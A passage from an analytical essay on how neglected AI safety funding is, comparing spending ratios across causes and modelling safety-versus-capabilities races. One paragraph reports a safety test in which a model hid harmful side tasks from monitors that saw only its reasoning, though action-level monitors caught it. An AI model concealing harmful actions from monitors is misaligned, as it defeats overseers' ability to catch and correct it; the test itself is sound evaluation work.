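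Even the 24 percent applies only if the labs and the government are doing work that the donor might otherwise have paid for. If the donor wants outside investigations and the labs' safety teams don't do any, those teams' budgets matter less in estimating how much good the donor's next dollar would do.

### The price of chips

A spending ratio can also change while attention to safety stays the same, because capabilities research uses so many chips. Suppose a lab has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, each paid $500,000 a year. The capabilities researchers use $5 billion of computing power and the safety researchers use $50 million. The lab then spends $5.5 billion on capabilities and $100 million on safety, a ratio of 55 to 1.

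If the price of chips doubles and each team uses as many as before, the lab spends $10.5 billion on capabilities and $150 million on safety, and the ratio rises to 70. If the price halves instead, the ratio falls to 40. The staff, the chips and the research are the same in all three cases. The lab has 10 times as many people on capabilities as on safety and gives them 100 times as much computing power, so the spending ratio lies between 10 and 100, depending on the price of chips.

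Hardware spending probably explains part of the difference between Olson's ratio of 28 to 1 and Benaich's 365 to 1, because it raises only his. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, though, since she counted safety staff inside the labs and he counted safety spending outside them.

Spending is also an unreliable measure of how fast AI is improving. Benaich cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) has fallen by 47 percent each quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. A lab could do much more each year with the same budget for running its models. Falling costs don't necessarily reduce spending, though. According to Air Street Press, cheaper training runs lead to more runs, which require more computing power.

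More computing power could still be an excellent use of the next dollar if the 100 safety researchers can't test their ideas on large models because they have only 1 percent of the lab's computing power. But the evidence for that would be a list of experiments they couldn't run, and the spending ratio doesn't show which experiments those are. Measuring computing power directly also requires a rule for which uses count as safety, as do proposals for fixed safety shares.

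### Safety's share of publications

The price of chips doesn't affect a comparison based on the number of papers. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives an older estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, or about 32 to 99 other papers for each safety paper. But the source is a machine-written wiki, so the estimate is weak evidence even for the period it describes and shouldn't be used as the current share.

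A new estimate would depend on how broadly it defined safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and explainability. Counting all of that as safety would raise safety's share of spending, but much of it doesn't address severe harm. Stanford HAI also reports that gains in privacy can reduce fairness, so more papers on one part of responsible AI don't necessarily mean more progress on the others.

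*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* applies the idea to the labs' own research. Its sample contains 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. A language model, Gemini-Flash-3, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and estimated how safety's share changed over time.

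This method is quick to repeat, but the purpose of research is often unclear from its title, and rounding counts a paper with a 55 percent probability of being about safety as entirely safety research and one with a 45 percent probability as not safety research at all. OpenAI's share is based on 59 posts over ten years, so a few doubtful cases could change it noticeably. A more serious problem is that labs choose what to publish. They have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so safety's share of publications is probably higher than its share of the work.

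### Does academic research on AI count towards safety?

Some researchers argue that most counts of the safety field miss much useful work, because far more academics work on AI than on research labeled AI safety. Robustness research, for example, tries to stop small disturbances from making a system fail, which makes the system both more useful and safer.

Companies also have reasons to do safety work. If engineers train a cleaning robot only to minimise dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. To sell the robot, the company has to give it goals that nobody can write down in full. Doing this is also a central problem in making advanced AI safe.

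The size of this indirect contribution depends on a few proportions. Let C be the share of academic AI work that goes to capabilities, and S the share that goes to making current systems safe. Let o be the share of capabilities work that also makes current systems safer, and t the share of safety work on current systems that also helps with severe risks from more advanced ones. Then:

share of academic AI work that helps with severe risks = t × (C × o + S)

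Suppose, with invented figures, that 90,000 academics work on AI, that C is 80 percent and S is 5 percent, and that o and t are both 10 percent. The share is then 1.3 percent, or 1,170 people, slightly more than the 1,100 safety workers counted in 2025. If each achieves a fifth as much as someone who works on severe risks directly, they are equivalent to 234 dedicated workers. Adding them to the 2025 count lowers the value of the next person by about 18 percent under logarithmic returns. If t is 1 percent instead, they are equivalent to 23 workers, and the value falls by 2 percent.

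Critics think that t is small because people working on a different problem rarely make progress on the hardest parts of this one. Much research on explaining AI decisions, for example, aims to make users trust a system, and an explanation can do that without accurately describing how the system works. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "does not manipulate people".

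According to Benaich, OpenAI ran a safety test to see whether its model GPT-6 Astra could carry out harmful side tasks without a monitor noticing. The model hid these tasks better than earlier models had when monitors saw only its written reasoning, but monitors that also saw its actions almost always caught it. A researcher doing ordinary reliability work, such as testing how well the model copes with noisy data, would be unlikely to discover either result.

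The defenders' best reply is that even a small share of a very large field can matter, and that the share may grow. As systems become more capable, companies and universities will have stronger reasons to work on problems that now interest only specialists. A donor who expects this should give less weight to the field's present size and look for work that will be useful before more researchers join, or that will help them once they do. But if advanced AI arrives before academic interest shifts, those researchers will be too late to help.

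Even a large indirect contribution might not change how AI safety ranks against other causes, since most causes benefit from research in related fields. 80,000 Hours already accounts for this help in its solvability scores. The ranking should change only if AI safety gets more of this help than other causes do and its solvability score doesn't reflect the difference.

Indirect work can also make some direct work more valuable. Suppose a safe system needs both reliable behaviour and the right goals, and academics make great progress on reliability while few people work on goals. Another dollar for reliability then achieves less than before, but another dollar for goals may achieve more because reliability is closer to being solved.

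## The two measures applied to nuclear war, climate change and farmed animals

If the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending shows how neglected AI safety is, the same kind of ratio should give sensible results for other causes. People who compare causes usually compare budgets instead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one analyst compared $4.04 billion a year for reducing nuclear risk with $79.8 million for AI safety research, which is about 50 times less.

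### Nuclear risk and AI safety in dollars

The $4.04 billion comes from a guess in an earlier 80,000 Hours profile that spending on nuclear risk was $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The analyst treated the two ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution (a curve with a long tail of high values) and took the mean. Using the median, $3.16 billion, would lower the factor from 50 to 40. Using the two ends of the range would give factors of 13 and 125.

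80,000 Hours had started from total spending of perhaps $10 billion or more, but discounted it because much of the money protects one country, or gives it an advantage, without making nuclear war less likely. In its newer profile, *Nuclear weapons*, it guesses that governments spend about $10 billion and counts this as $1 billion, since little of the work concerns a large war between nuclear powers. It says it is extremely uncertain about this.

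The $79.8 million left out safety work at companies. When a critic pointed this out, the analyst raised the total to $114 million, which lowered the factor to 35. A fuller estimate of AI safety spending, covering eleven US groups, US government work and safety staff at the labs, is $564 million. The newer figure for nuclear risk, $1 billion, is less than twice that. But 80,000 Hours reached the $1 billion by counting each nuclear dollar as ten cents, and nobody has discounted the safety dollars in the same way. Without the discount, nuclear spending is $10 billion and the factor is 18.

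None of this had much effect on the analyst's conclusion that AI has about 60 million times as much near-term extinction risk per dollar of spending as nuclear war. Almost all of that difference came from an estimate that the yearly risk from AI is 1.69 million times higher than the risk from nuclear war. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of existential catastrophe within 100 years at around 10 percent for AI and 0.01 percent for nuclear war, a difference of only 1,000 times. The analyst later preferred expected deaths to extinction risk as a measure, and was then unsure which problem was more pressing.

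### Philanthropic money or all money?

The critic's main objection was that philanthropic, private and government money can't replace one another, because each kind of funder can do things the others can't. Governments spend a lot on nuclear risk and donors spend very little, so a donor may still find obvious work that nobody has done. 80,000 Hours also suspects there are neglected opportunities in nuclear risk reduction. It puts philanthropic spending at $30 million to $35 million a year, down from around $50 million before the MacArthur Foundation, the largest donor, left the field.

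Assuming logarithmic returns, if all the money pays for the same work, MacArthur's departure took $15 million from a field of about $1 billion and raised the value of the next dollar by only 1.5 percent. If donors' money pays for entirely separate work, the departure raised that value by 43 percent.

The analyst wanted to count funding from all sources. They argued that anyone who counts only philanthropic funding should also count only the part of the problem that philanthropists can solve. They also suspected that the obvious work might have hidden flaws, since otherwise governments would pay for it. The critic replied that governments won't pay for some of the best work because it consists of challenging or lobbying them, and that such work can become more valuable as public budgets grow. This is a good reason to look separately at funding for advocacy, but a weaker reason to do so for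 technical research, which a government could fund itself.

Philanthropic money is in demand. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports that a new group of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications and chose 12. But this doesn't show how good the rejected projects were.

A donor could also count the money going to one solution instead of the whole problem. For example, governments spend billions on nuclear security, but few people work on how to feed the world if smoke from a nuclear war blocks out sunlight. The analyst's worry about hidden flaws applies here too.

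Counting only philanthropic money reverses the original comparison. Donors' $30 million for nuclear risk is less than a quarter of the $133 million Benaich estimates for eleven US AI safety groups.

### Nuclear weapons as the opponent

The relative measure compares spending on reducing a risk with spending that opposes it, and for nuclear risk the obvious opposing figure is spending on the weapons. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025. That is 119 times the $1 billion of quality-adjusted spending on risk reduction, but 12 times the unadjusted $10 billion. The arsenal estimate is also rough. For example, ICAN found no reliable figure for China, so it assumed that 4 percent of the country's military budget went to nuclear weapons.

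US budgets allow a closer comparison. The *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* of NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads, lists $19.3 billion for weapons and $2.4 billion for nonproliferation in 2025, a ratio of 8. The agency's 2027 request would raise the ratio to 11.5. Including the military's separate spending on the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads raises the 2025 ratio to about 29. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the nonproliferation programmes aim to reduce the threat of proliferation and nuclear terrorism. They are only indirectly relevant to a war between states that already have nuclear weapons.

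It isn't clear that spending on arsenals makes nuclear war more likely. ICAN thinks the weapons endanger everyone, while supporters of deterrence think the threat of retaliation prevents attacks. 80,000 Hours says the effect of modernising the weapons is unclear. A nuclear missile that an enemy can't distinguish from a conventional one probably adds to the danger, whereas a safer warhead design would reduce it. Spending on either counts as opposition in the ratio. The danger also comes from about 12,000 existing warheads, which would remain if all the spending stopped.

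### Fossil fuels as the opponent

By the relative measure, climate change isn't neglected, because clean energy gets more investment than the fossil fuels that make the problem worse. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Investment 2026* puts clean energy investment in 2026 at $2.2 trillion. OGN's *Clean energy overtakes fossils in investment* reports the agency's figure for fossil fuels as $1.2 trillion, or about 55 cents for every dollar of clean investment.

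This reverses if the remedy is defined more narrowly. The $2.2 trillion includes grids, storage and nuclear power, as IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* explains. Renewable power projects alone receive about $665 billion a year, according to Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers $260 billion in 2025*, and fossil fuel investment is 1.8 times that. But this comparison is uneven, because the fossil figure covers both producing the fuel and generating power from it, as IEA's *The financial choices shaping our energy futures* notes.

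Fossil fuel investment works against cutting emissions, since a new coal power station can run for decades. It's less clear that all $2.2 trillion counts as work on climate change, because countries also invest in clean energy to depend less on foreign fuel, and investors in a solar farm usually expect a profit. Down To Earth reports that clean energy, electrification and efficiency saved the five largest importing regions about $260 billion in import costs in 2025. 80,000 Hours puts spending on climate change in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

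Yearly investment also changes much faster than the energy system. According to the IEA, investment in fossil fuel supply was 30 percent higher than investment in electricity in 2015, but by 2025 investment in electricity was about 50 percent higher. Fossil fuels still provide about 80 percent of the world's energy, which OGN attributes to infrastructure built in the past. A donor who looked only at the yearly ratio would miss most of the remaining problem.

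### The livestock industry as the opponent

Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* found that 211 organisations in 50 countries spent $259.6 million a year on farmed animal advocacy. To exceed the nuclear ratio of 119, the livestock industry would have to spend $31 billion a year, or about $4 for each person on Earth. People almost certainly spend much more than that on meat, eggs and milk, so ranking the cause doesn't require an exact total for the industry. If the industry spends $1 trillion a year (an assumed figure), the ratio is about 3,850.

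This money causes the problem because it pays for raising the animals. But most of it, such as what farmers spend on feed, doesn't work against the advocates the way a rival campaign would.

The industry's money can even increase what advocates achieve. Farmed Animal Funders' *Working Together to End Factory Farming*, a donor network's account of its own field, claims that over 1,000 companies have fulfilled pledges to remove battery cages from their egg supply. It also cites an estimate that 95 million fewer hens are in such cages than ten years ago. Egg producers and their customers presumably paid for most of the new housing, so the advocates redirected a budget much larger than their own. The same campaign could have helped more hens if the industry had been bigger.

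Funding for farmed animals can also be compared with funding for other charities. Animal Grantmakers reports over $160 million for farmed animals and $7.4 billion, about 46 times as much, for all US animal protection in 2022. This comparison is closer to 80,000 Hours' comparison between AI risk and the Nature Conservancy, because the larger sum goes to other good causes rather than to an opponent.

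### Where the order changes

The table uses the broad estimate of AI safety spending and the minimum lab costs that Benaich's claim implies.

| Cause | Spending on the problem | Spending on the opposing activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | $260 million | Livestock industry: almost certainly over $31 billion | Over 119 |
| AI safety | $564 million | AI labs: $48.5 billion | 86 |
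| Nuclear war | $1 billion, adjusted for quality | Nuclear arsenals: $118.8 billion | 119 |
| Climate change | $2.2 trillion | Fossil fuels: $1.2 trillion | 0.55 |

The rows are ordered by absolute neglectedness, with the smallest budget first. By the relative measure, farmed animals stay first and climate change last, but nuclear war moves ahead of AI safety. This change depends entirely on 80,000 Hours' quality adjustment. Without it, using the full $10 billion, the nuclear ratio falls to 12 and both measures give the same order.

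If only the eleven US groups count, AI safety has the smallest budget of the four causes, at $133 million. The ratio of AI capabilities spending to safety spending then rises to 365, but farmed animals would still be the most neglected by ratio if the livestock industry spends more than $95 billion a year, or about $12 per person worldwide. If only philanthropic money counts, nuclear risk has the smallest budget.

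These changes in ranking come from differences that would be small on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale. Ratios of 86 and 119 differ by 0.3 points, and $564 million and $1 billion differ by half a point. Climate change is the only cause that both measures clearly separate from the others.

### One unit for every cause, or an opponent for each?

The main argument for absolute measures is that a dollar is the same unit for every cause. Ratios can't rank causes that have no opponent. No industry spends money spreading malaria, so the ratio for malaria would be zero, and malaria would look less neglected than climate change no matter how little money it received.

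Relative measures make more sense when someone is spending money to undo the work. Companies that make nuclear weapons paid lobbyists in the United States and France more than $138 million in 2025, according to ICAN, about four times what philanthropists spent on nuclear risk. Some of this lobbying was unrelated to nuclear weapons. They brought in less than 1 percent of Boeing's revenue, for example. But a campaigner who ignored the lobbyists would overestimate the chance of winning.

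But an extra dollar can achieve less against a richer opponent. Suppose the campaigners' chance of winning a vote equals their share of all the money spent on lobbying. If each side spends $10 million, another $1 million from the campaigners raises their chance from 50 percent to 52.4 percent. If the other side spends $90 million instead, the extra $1 million raises their chance from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, a gain less than half as large.

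The choice of which opposing spending to count is also partly arbitrary. For nuclear risk, it could be the $138 million of lobbying, the $118.8 billion spent on arsenals, or the roughly $1.8 trillion that the nine nuclear-armed states spend on their militaries. Dividing these by philanthropic spending of $30 million gives ratios of about 5, 4,000 and 60,000. Absolute measures have a similar problem, since spending to reduce nuclear risk could be $30 million or $10 billion depending on what counts, but a ratio has this problem with both of its figures.

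It makes more sense to weigh AI capabilities spending against safety work than to weigh spending on nuclear arsenals against work to prevent nuclear war, because capabilities spending creates the systems that safety work is meant to make safe. But like the livestock industry's money, capabilities spending can also be redirected. A campaign that persuaded a lab to move 1 percent of its budget into safety would achieve more at a larger lab.

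### When would AI safety stop being neglected?

In 2023, a user of the same forum asked what it would look like for AI safety to no longer be neglected. The user had heard well-informed people disagree about whether that was close. One respondent compared this to the global campaign against climate change and to the US military and its suppliers. In the respondent's description, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety. Perhaps tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and laws, and many more would develop specific technologies, often without seeing their jobs as altruistic. There would be backup plans, and the world would be at least plausibly on track to deal with the problem.

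The last condition concerns success, not resources. Another participant, replying to a similar suggestion, wanted to count the chance of success under tractability rather than neglectedness. Otherwise a well-funded field that faced a very hard problem would remain "neglected" forever.

The military example also shows how much the results depend on how spending is classified. The answer counted US military spending as work on a pressing problem because it is partly meant to deter an invasion of Taiwan and nuclear war. In the ratio for nuclear risk, some of the same money counts as spending that increases the risk.

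The participant who gave this answer also described a much lower standard, which would be met once AI safety was no longer so neglected that it was automatically the best choice for everyone. At that point, someone much better suited to another important cause should work on that cause instead. Another participant said media attention alone wouldn't meet even this standard, noting that Congress had rejected a good plan for preventing pandemics even after COVID-19.

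Another answer quantified the lower standard by comparing AI safety with preventing existential catastrophes from pandemics, which received roughly $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality. If returns are logarithmic and AI safety scores ten times higher on importance and tractability combined, the next dollar does equal good in both fields once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. If it scores 100 times higher, the level is $100 billion.

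The same answer suggested that once AI safety received $1 billion, a moderate advantage in pandemic work would be reason enough for a talented person to choose it. A moderate advantage seems too small. If the two fields had equal budgets and the other factors favored AI safety tenfold, that person would have to be ten times as productive in pandemic work to do as much good there.

Participants estimated AI safety spending in 2022 at $200 million to $300 million. Spending would have to grow about eighteenfold from the later estimate of $564 million to reach the $10 billion target. Because the target depends on funding for the other cause, it would rise to $20 billion if spending on pandemics doubled to $2 billion.

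## Safety and capabilities as a race: what an extra dollar buys

Comparing safety spending with capabilities spending makes most sense if the two fields are in a race, and safety research has to get far enough before AI becomes dangerous. Lee's 2025 open letter to policymakers, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, relies on this idea. It calls on governments to spend far more on alignment and argues that this would help even if it also drew more money into capabilities.

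### The letter's argument

Lee mainly compares AI safety funding with military spending. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its armed forces, 8,000 times the $0.1 billion that Lee estimates for AI safety. According to Lee, anyone content with these budgets must believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. A commenter objected that the right ratio between two budgets needn't match the ratio between two risks. Lee links the two ratios in a footnote by assuming that a 10 percent increase in either budget would reduce its risk by a similar proportion. 80,000 Hours' comparison with environmental groups relied on a similar assumption.

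Lee makes the comparison with capabilities spending in reply to a different worry, that alarming governments about AI would lead them to build it faster. Lee claims that in a race, doubling alignment funding should have about the same effect as halving capabilities funding. Lee estimates that alignment receives $100 million to $200 million a year and capabilities $200 billion to over $600 billion. Doubling alignment funding would therefore cost at most $200 million a year, while halving capabilities funding would mean cutting at least $100 billion a year.

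If the letter led governments to add $1 billion to both alignment and capabilities funding, alignment funding would rise sixfold, from $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion, while capabilities funding would rise 0.5 percent, from $200 billion to $201 billion. Lee concedes that capabilities may depend more on money, and that it might take four times the alignment funding to match a halving of capabilities. That difference hardly matters here, because the two increases would cancel out only if a given percentage increase in capabilities spending mattered about 360 times as much as the same percentage increase in alignment spending. With the broader estimate of $564 million for safety and $48.5 billion for the labs, it would still have to matter 50 times as much.

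If the outcome depends only on safety spending divided by capabilities spending, the current ratio of capabilities to safety spending is the number of capabilities dollars that an extra safety dollar can attract before it does net harm. On the broader figures that ratio is 86, so a safety programme that attracted $10 of capabilities spending for each of its own dollars would still help, but one that attracted $100 would do harm.

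The claim that doubling the smaller sum is cheaper is less certain. A law or international agreement could remove $100 billion of capabilities spending without anyone paying $100 billion for it. The relevant cost would be the cost of campaigning for the law, scaled up to account for the chance that the campaign fails. Lee guesses that even if the United States, China and the European Union halted the most advanced work, capabilities funding would effectively fall only tenfold. The race would continue, and more alignment funding would still help.

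Commenters also asked what the money would buy. One argued that a budget needs concrete plans and that nobody in alignment has them. Lee suggested better network security at AI labs, promising but expensive safety measures, research grants, public education, and a reserve for compensating people and businesses if a government had to shut AI systems down. Lee also argued that uncertainty isn't a reason to spend little. If 10 percent more spending has a 50 percent chance of cutting the risk by 10 percent, and otherwise does nothing, the expected cut is still 5 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the 50 percent is a guess about tractability, and at 1 percent the expected cut would be 0.1 percent. Another commenter thought more spending would obviously speed up AI, in which case the money wouldn't count as safety spending.

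### A race to a deadline

An extra safety dollar doesn't necessarily become more valuable as the gap between capabilities and safety spending widens, even if relative funding decides the race. Two simple models, made up for illustration and not fitted to data, show why.

In the deadline model, dangerous AI arrives once the world has spent a total of C* on capabilities. If capabilities receive c dollars a year, arrival takes C*/c years. If safety receives s dollars a year, its total by then is:

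safety's stock at arrival = s × C*/c

The stock depends on s/c, so doubling safety spending has the same effect as halving capabilities spending, as Lee claims. Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more dollar is proportional to one divided by the stock, or c/(sC*). If C* is fixed, this value is proportional to c/s, the relative measure of neglectedness.

Suppose C* is $1,000 billion, safety receives $1 billion a year and capabilities receive $100 billion. AI becomes dangerous after ten years, when safety has received $10 billion in total. If safety instead receives $2 billion a year and capabilities $500 billion, AI becomes dangerous after two years, when safety has received only $4 billion. An extra $1 billion adds 10 percent to total safety spending in the first case and 25 percent in the second, so it is worth 2.5 times as much in the second. Someone who looked only at safety's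 yearly budget would expect it to be worth half as much.

The answer changes if the donor makes a yearly pledge. A permanent rise in safety's yearly budget is worth 1/s per unit, which is the absolute measure. In the slower race, a pledge of $1 billion a year costs $10 billion in total and adds 100 percent to the stock. In the faster race, it costs $2 billion and adds 50 percent. Each dollar adds a larger percentage in the faster race, but the donor has time to give fewer dollars. So a donor with a fixed sum to give should care about the ratio of safety to capabilities spending, while a researcher deciding whether to spend the rest of their career on safety should care more about the size of the safety field.

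Suppose nobody knows how much safety research is enough, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any doubling between $1 billion and $100 billion. A stock of $10 billion then has a 50 percent chance of being enough, and an extra $1 billion adds about 2 percentage points. A stock of $4 billion has only a 30 percent chance, but an extra $1 billion adds about 5 points. The extra money is worth more when the stock is smaller, but only up to a point. If the stock were $100 million, another $100 million would add nothing, because the total would still be below the $1 billion minimum.

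The result also depends on safety research staying useful. If only research from the final two years applies to the systems that turn out to be dangerous, the useful stock is $2 billion in the slower race and $4 billion in the faster one. A dollar spent during those two years is then worth half as much in the faster race. The effect is also weaker if the field starts with a stock of research that is still useful. With $5 billion of such research, the faster race makes an extra dollar worth 1.7 times as much instead of 2.5.

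C* is also not really constant. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen quickly, which brings the deadline closer even when capabilities spending stays the same. A donor who tracked only the spending ratio would miss this. The ratio would also mislead them if capabilities spending rose because chips had become more expensive, since C* would rise too and the deadline might not move.

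### A contest over a fixed period

The deadline model has the odd feature that being further behind always makes a dollar more valuable, as long as returns stay logarithmic. A contest model avoids this by treating the chance of a good outcome directly. Suppose safety and capabilities compete over a fixed period, in which they spend s and c, and the chance of a good outcome is:

p = s/(s + kc)

The constant k is the harm done by a dollar of capabilities spending relative to the good done by a dollar of safety spending. With k = 0.01, $100 of capabilities spending offsets $1 of safety spending. If safety has $1 billion and capabilities have $100 billion, the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent. Either doubling safety spending or halving capabilities spending raises that chance to 67 percent.

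The gain from a little more safety spending is p(1 − p)/s. The 1/s is absolute neglectedness. Capabilities spending enters only through p(1 − p), which is largest when the outcome is evenly balanced and shrinks towards zero when one side is nearly certain to win. With safety at $1 billion, the gain per extra $1 billion is 16 percentage points when capabilities spending is $25 billion, 25 points at $100 billion and 16 points again at $400 billion. (These are rates for small additions. A whole extra billion would double safety's budget and add about 9, 17 and 13 points.)

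The table compares the two models. It gives the value of an extra dollar in the deadline model as a multiple of its value in the top row.

| Safety and capabilities spending | Ratio | Deadline: safety's stock at arrival | Deadline: value of an extra dollar | Contest: chance of a good outcome | Contest: gain per extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion and $100 billion | 100 | $10 billion | 1 | 50% | 25 points |
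| $1 billion and $25 billion | 25 | $40 billion | 0.25 | 80% | 16 points |
| $1 billion and $400 billion | 400 | $2.5 billion | 4 | 20% | 16 points |
| $2 billion and $200 billion | 100 | $10 billion | 1 | 50% | 12.5 points |
| $2 billion and $500 billion | 250 | $4 billion | 2.5 | 29% | 10 points |

If safety and capabilities spending both double, their ratio stays at 100, and an extra dollar for safety keeps its value in the deadline model but loses half of it in the contest. If safety spending doubles while capabilities spending rises fivefold, the dollar is worth 2.5 times as much in the deadline model and about 40 percent as much in the contest. Both models accept Lee's premise that only relative funding decides the outcome, so a donor can't tell from that premise whether being further outspent makes the next dollar more valuable or less.

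Most of the disagreement comes from what capabilities spending does to the time available. Suppose it brings the deadline closer and lowers the chance of success, which equals the stock at arrival divided by the stock plus $10 billion. In the top row, a single $1 billion gift then adds 2.4 percentage points to that chance. If capabilities spending quadruples, the same gift adds 5.9 points. But a pledge of $1 billion a year until arrival adds 17 points in the top row and only 13 after the quadrupling, because the donor makes fewer payments. Doubling safety's budget adds as much as the pledge in both cases.

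The contest model probably greatly overstates how much money can reduce the risk. With Hilton's estimate of a 10 percent risk of catastrophe (p = 90 percent), doubling safety spending would cut the risk to 5.3 percent, nearly in half. Wiblin thought that doubling the effort would reduce it by only around 1 percent. Raising both s and kc to the power of about 0.016 makes the model match his guess. Capabilities spending then barely affects the value of a safety dollar: quadrupling it raises that value by less than 2 percent, while doubling safety spending cuts the value in half. If only relative funding matters and safety money has a weak effect, then capabilities money has a weak effect too, and the size of the safety field is the better guide to the value of a safety dollar.

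### Published models of the race

Economists and philosophers have modelled the race in more detail, but most of them study how competing companies behave, not what a donor's dollar achieves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; also published in *AI and Society* in 2016) is an early example. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI works safely, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

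The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At 0, they don't care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A team that cuts its precautions slightly wins more often, but each of its wins becomes more dangerous. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, these effects balance when:

level of precaution = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 80 percent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

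This model doesn't include budgets, so it has no spending ratio. Two races with the same spending on safety and capabilities could have very different risks if one had five hostile teams and the other had two that trusted each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety gains little speed. A donor could pay for some of that, though it would look more like diplomacy than alignment research.

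Two small changes to the model, which Armstrong and colleagues don't make, suggest how safety research might affect such a race. In the starting case, two hostile teams have no information about skill, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If research reduces the speed lost to precautions by 10 percent, the teams take more precautions and the risk falls to 44 percent. If research instead prevents a tenth of the disasters that missing precautions would cause, the teams cut their precautions from 0.5 to 0.39 and the risk rises to 55 percent. This second kind of research would have to prevent more than half of those disasters to bring the risk below 50 percent. Real companies don't adjust their precautions this finely, so the exact figures mean little, but the increase in risk is worrying for a donor who pays for safety work that labs can use as a reason to go faster.

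*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited budgets between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people). Spending on safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

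Giving every firm more resources always brings the arrival of advanced AI closer, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety, because firms can spend more on both safety and capabilities. Larger total budgets could therefore make AI safer in a concentrated industry but more dangerous in a crowded one. With the same budgets, firms in a crowded industry spend more on capabilities relative to safety, so the ratio is partly a result of competition.

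*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate they can't change. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the firms are level, they pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety and race if they are far ahead. Faster safety progress moves the boundary between pausing and racing, but racing is still an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms' top speed. A donor who speeds up safety research therefore can't assume that firms will wait for it.

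*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. The labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6 percent, mostly because safety researchers would have more time, although how much they learn also depends on safety's share of computing power. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario as an input, so the size of the fall is not a forecast. Still, the deadline model values extra safety spending so highly in a short race partly because it holds the length of the race fixed, whereas in Gan's scenario most of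 the fall in risk comes from lengthening the race.

In these models, labs choose their own mix of speed and safety, and they may change it when someone else pays for safety. Suppose a donor gives a lab $100 million for safety research and the lab cuts its own safety budget by $60 million. The donation has added only $40 million of safety research and freed $60 million for the lab to spend on anything else, including capabilities. A grant to an independent group avoids this direct substitution, but a lab could still do less of its own work on a problem that outsiders were already studying.

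### Does capabilities work also help safety?

In the deadline and contest models, every dollar spent on capabilities harms safety. Many people in the field object that more capable AI also helps safety researchers. It gives them better tools, such as models that write code and run experiments, and lets them study failures that don't appear in weaker models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help build their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way.

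Better tools don't necessarily make an extra dollar for safety more valuable. Suppose they let every dollar buy ten times as much research. In the slower race, safety's stock would be equivalent to $100 billion instead of $10 billion, and an extra $1 billion would buy the equivalent of $10 billion. That would still add 10 percent to the stock, so under logarithmic returns the value of the next dollar wouldn't change. But the field would be in a much better position, which is a reason to worry less about how much more is spent on capabilities.

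Timing matters more. Suppose the tools arrive when 80 percent of C* has gone into capabilities, which in the slower race is after eight years. Safety spending will total $8 billion by then, and the $2 billion spent in the last two years will be equivalent to $20 billion without the tools. A dollar spent in those two years is worth 3.6 times as much as it would have been without the tools, and a dollar spent earlier is worth only 36 percent as much. A donor confident of this would save their money until then. In the faster race, however, the tools would be available for only about five months before the deadline, and a donor might struggle to find researchers, computing power and worthwhile experiments in time.

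### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

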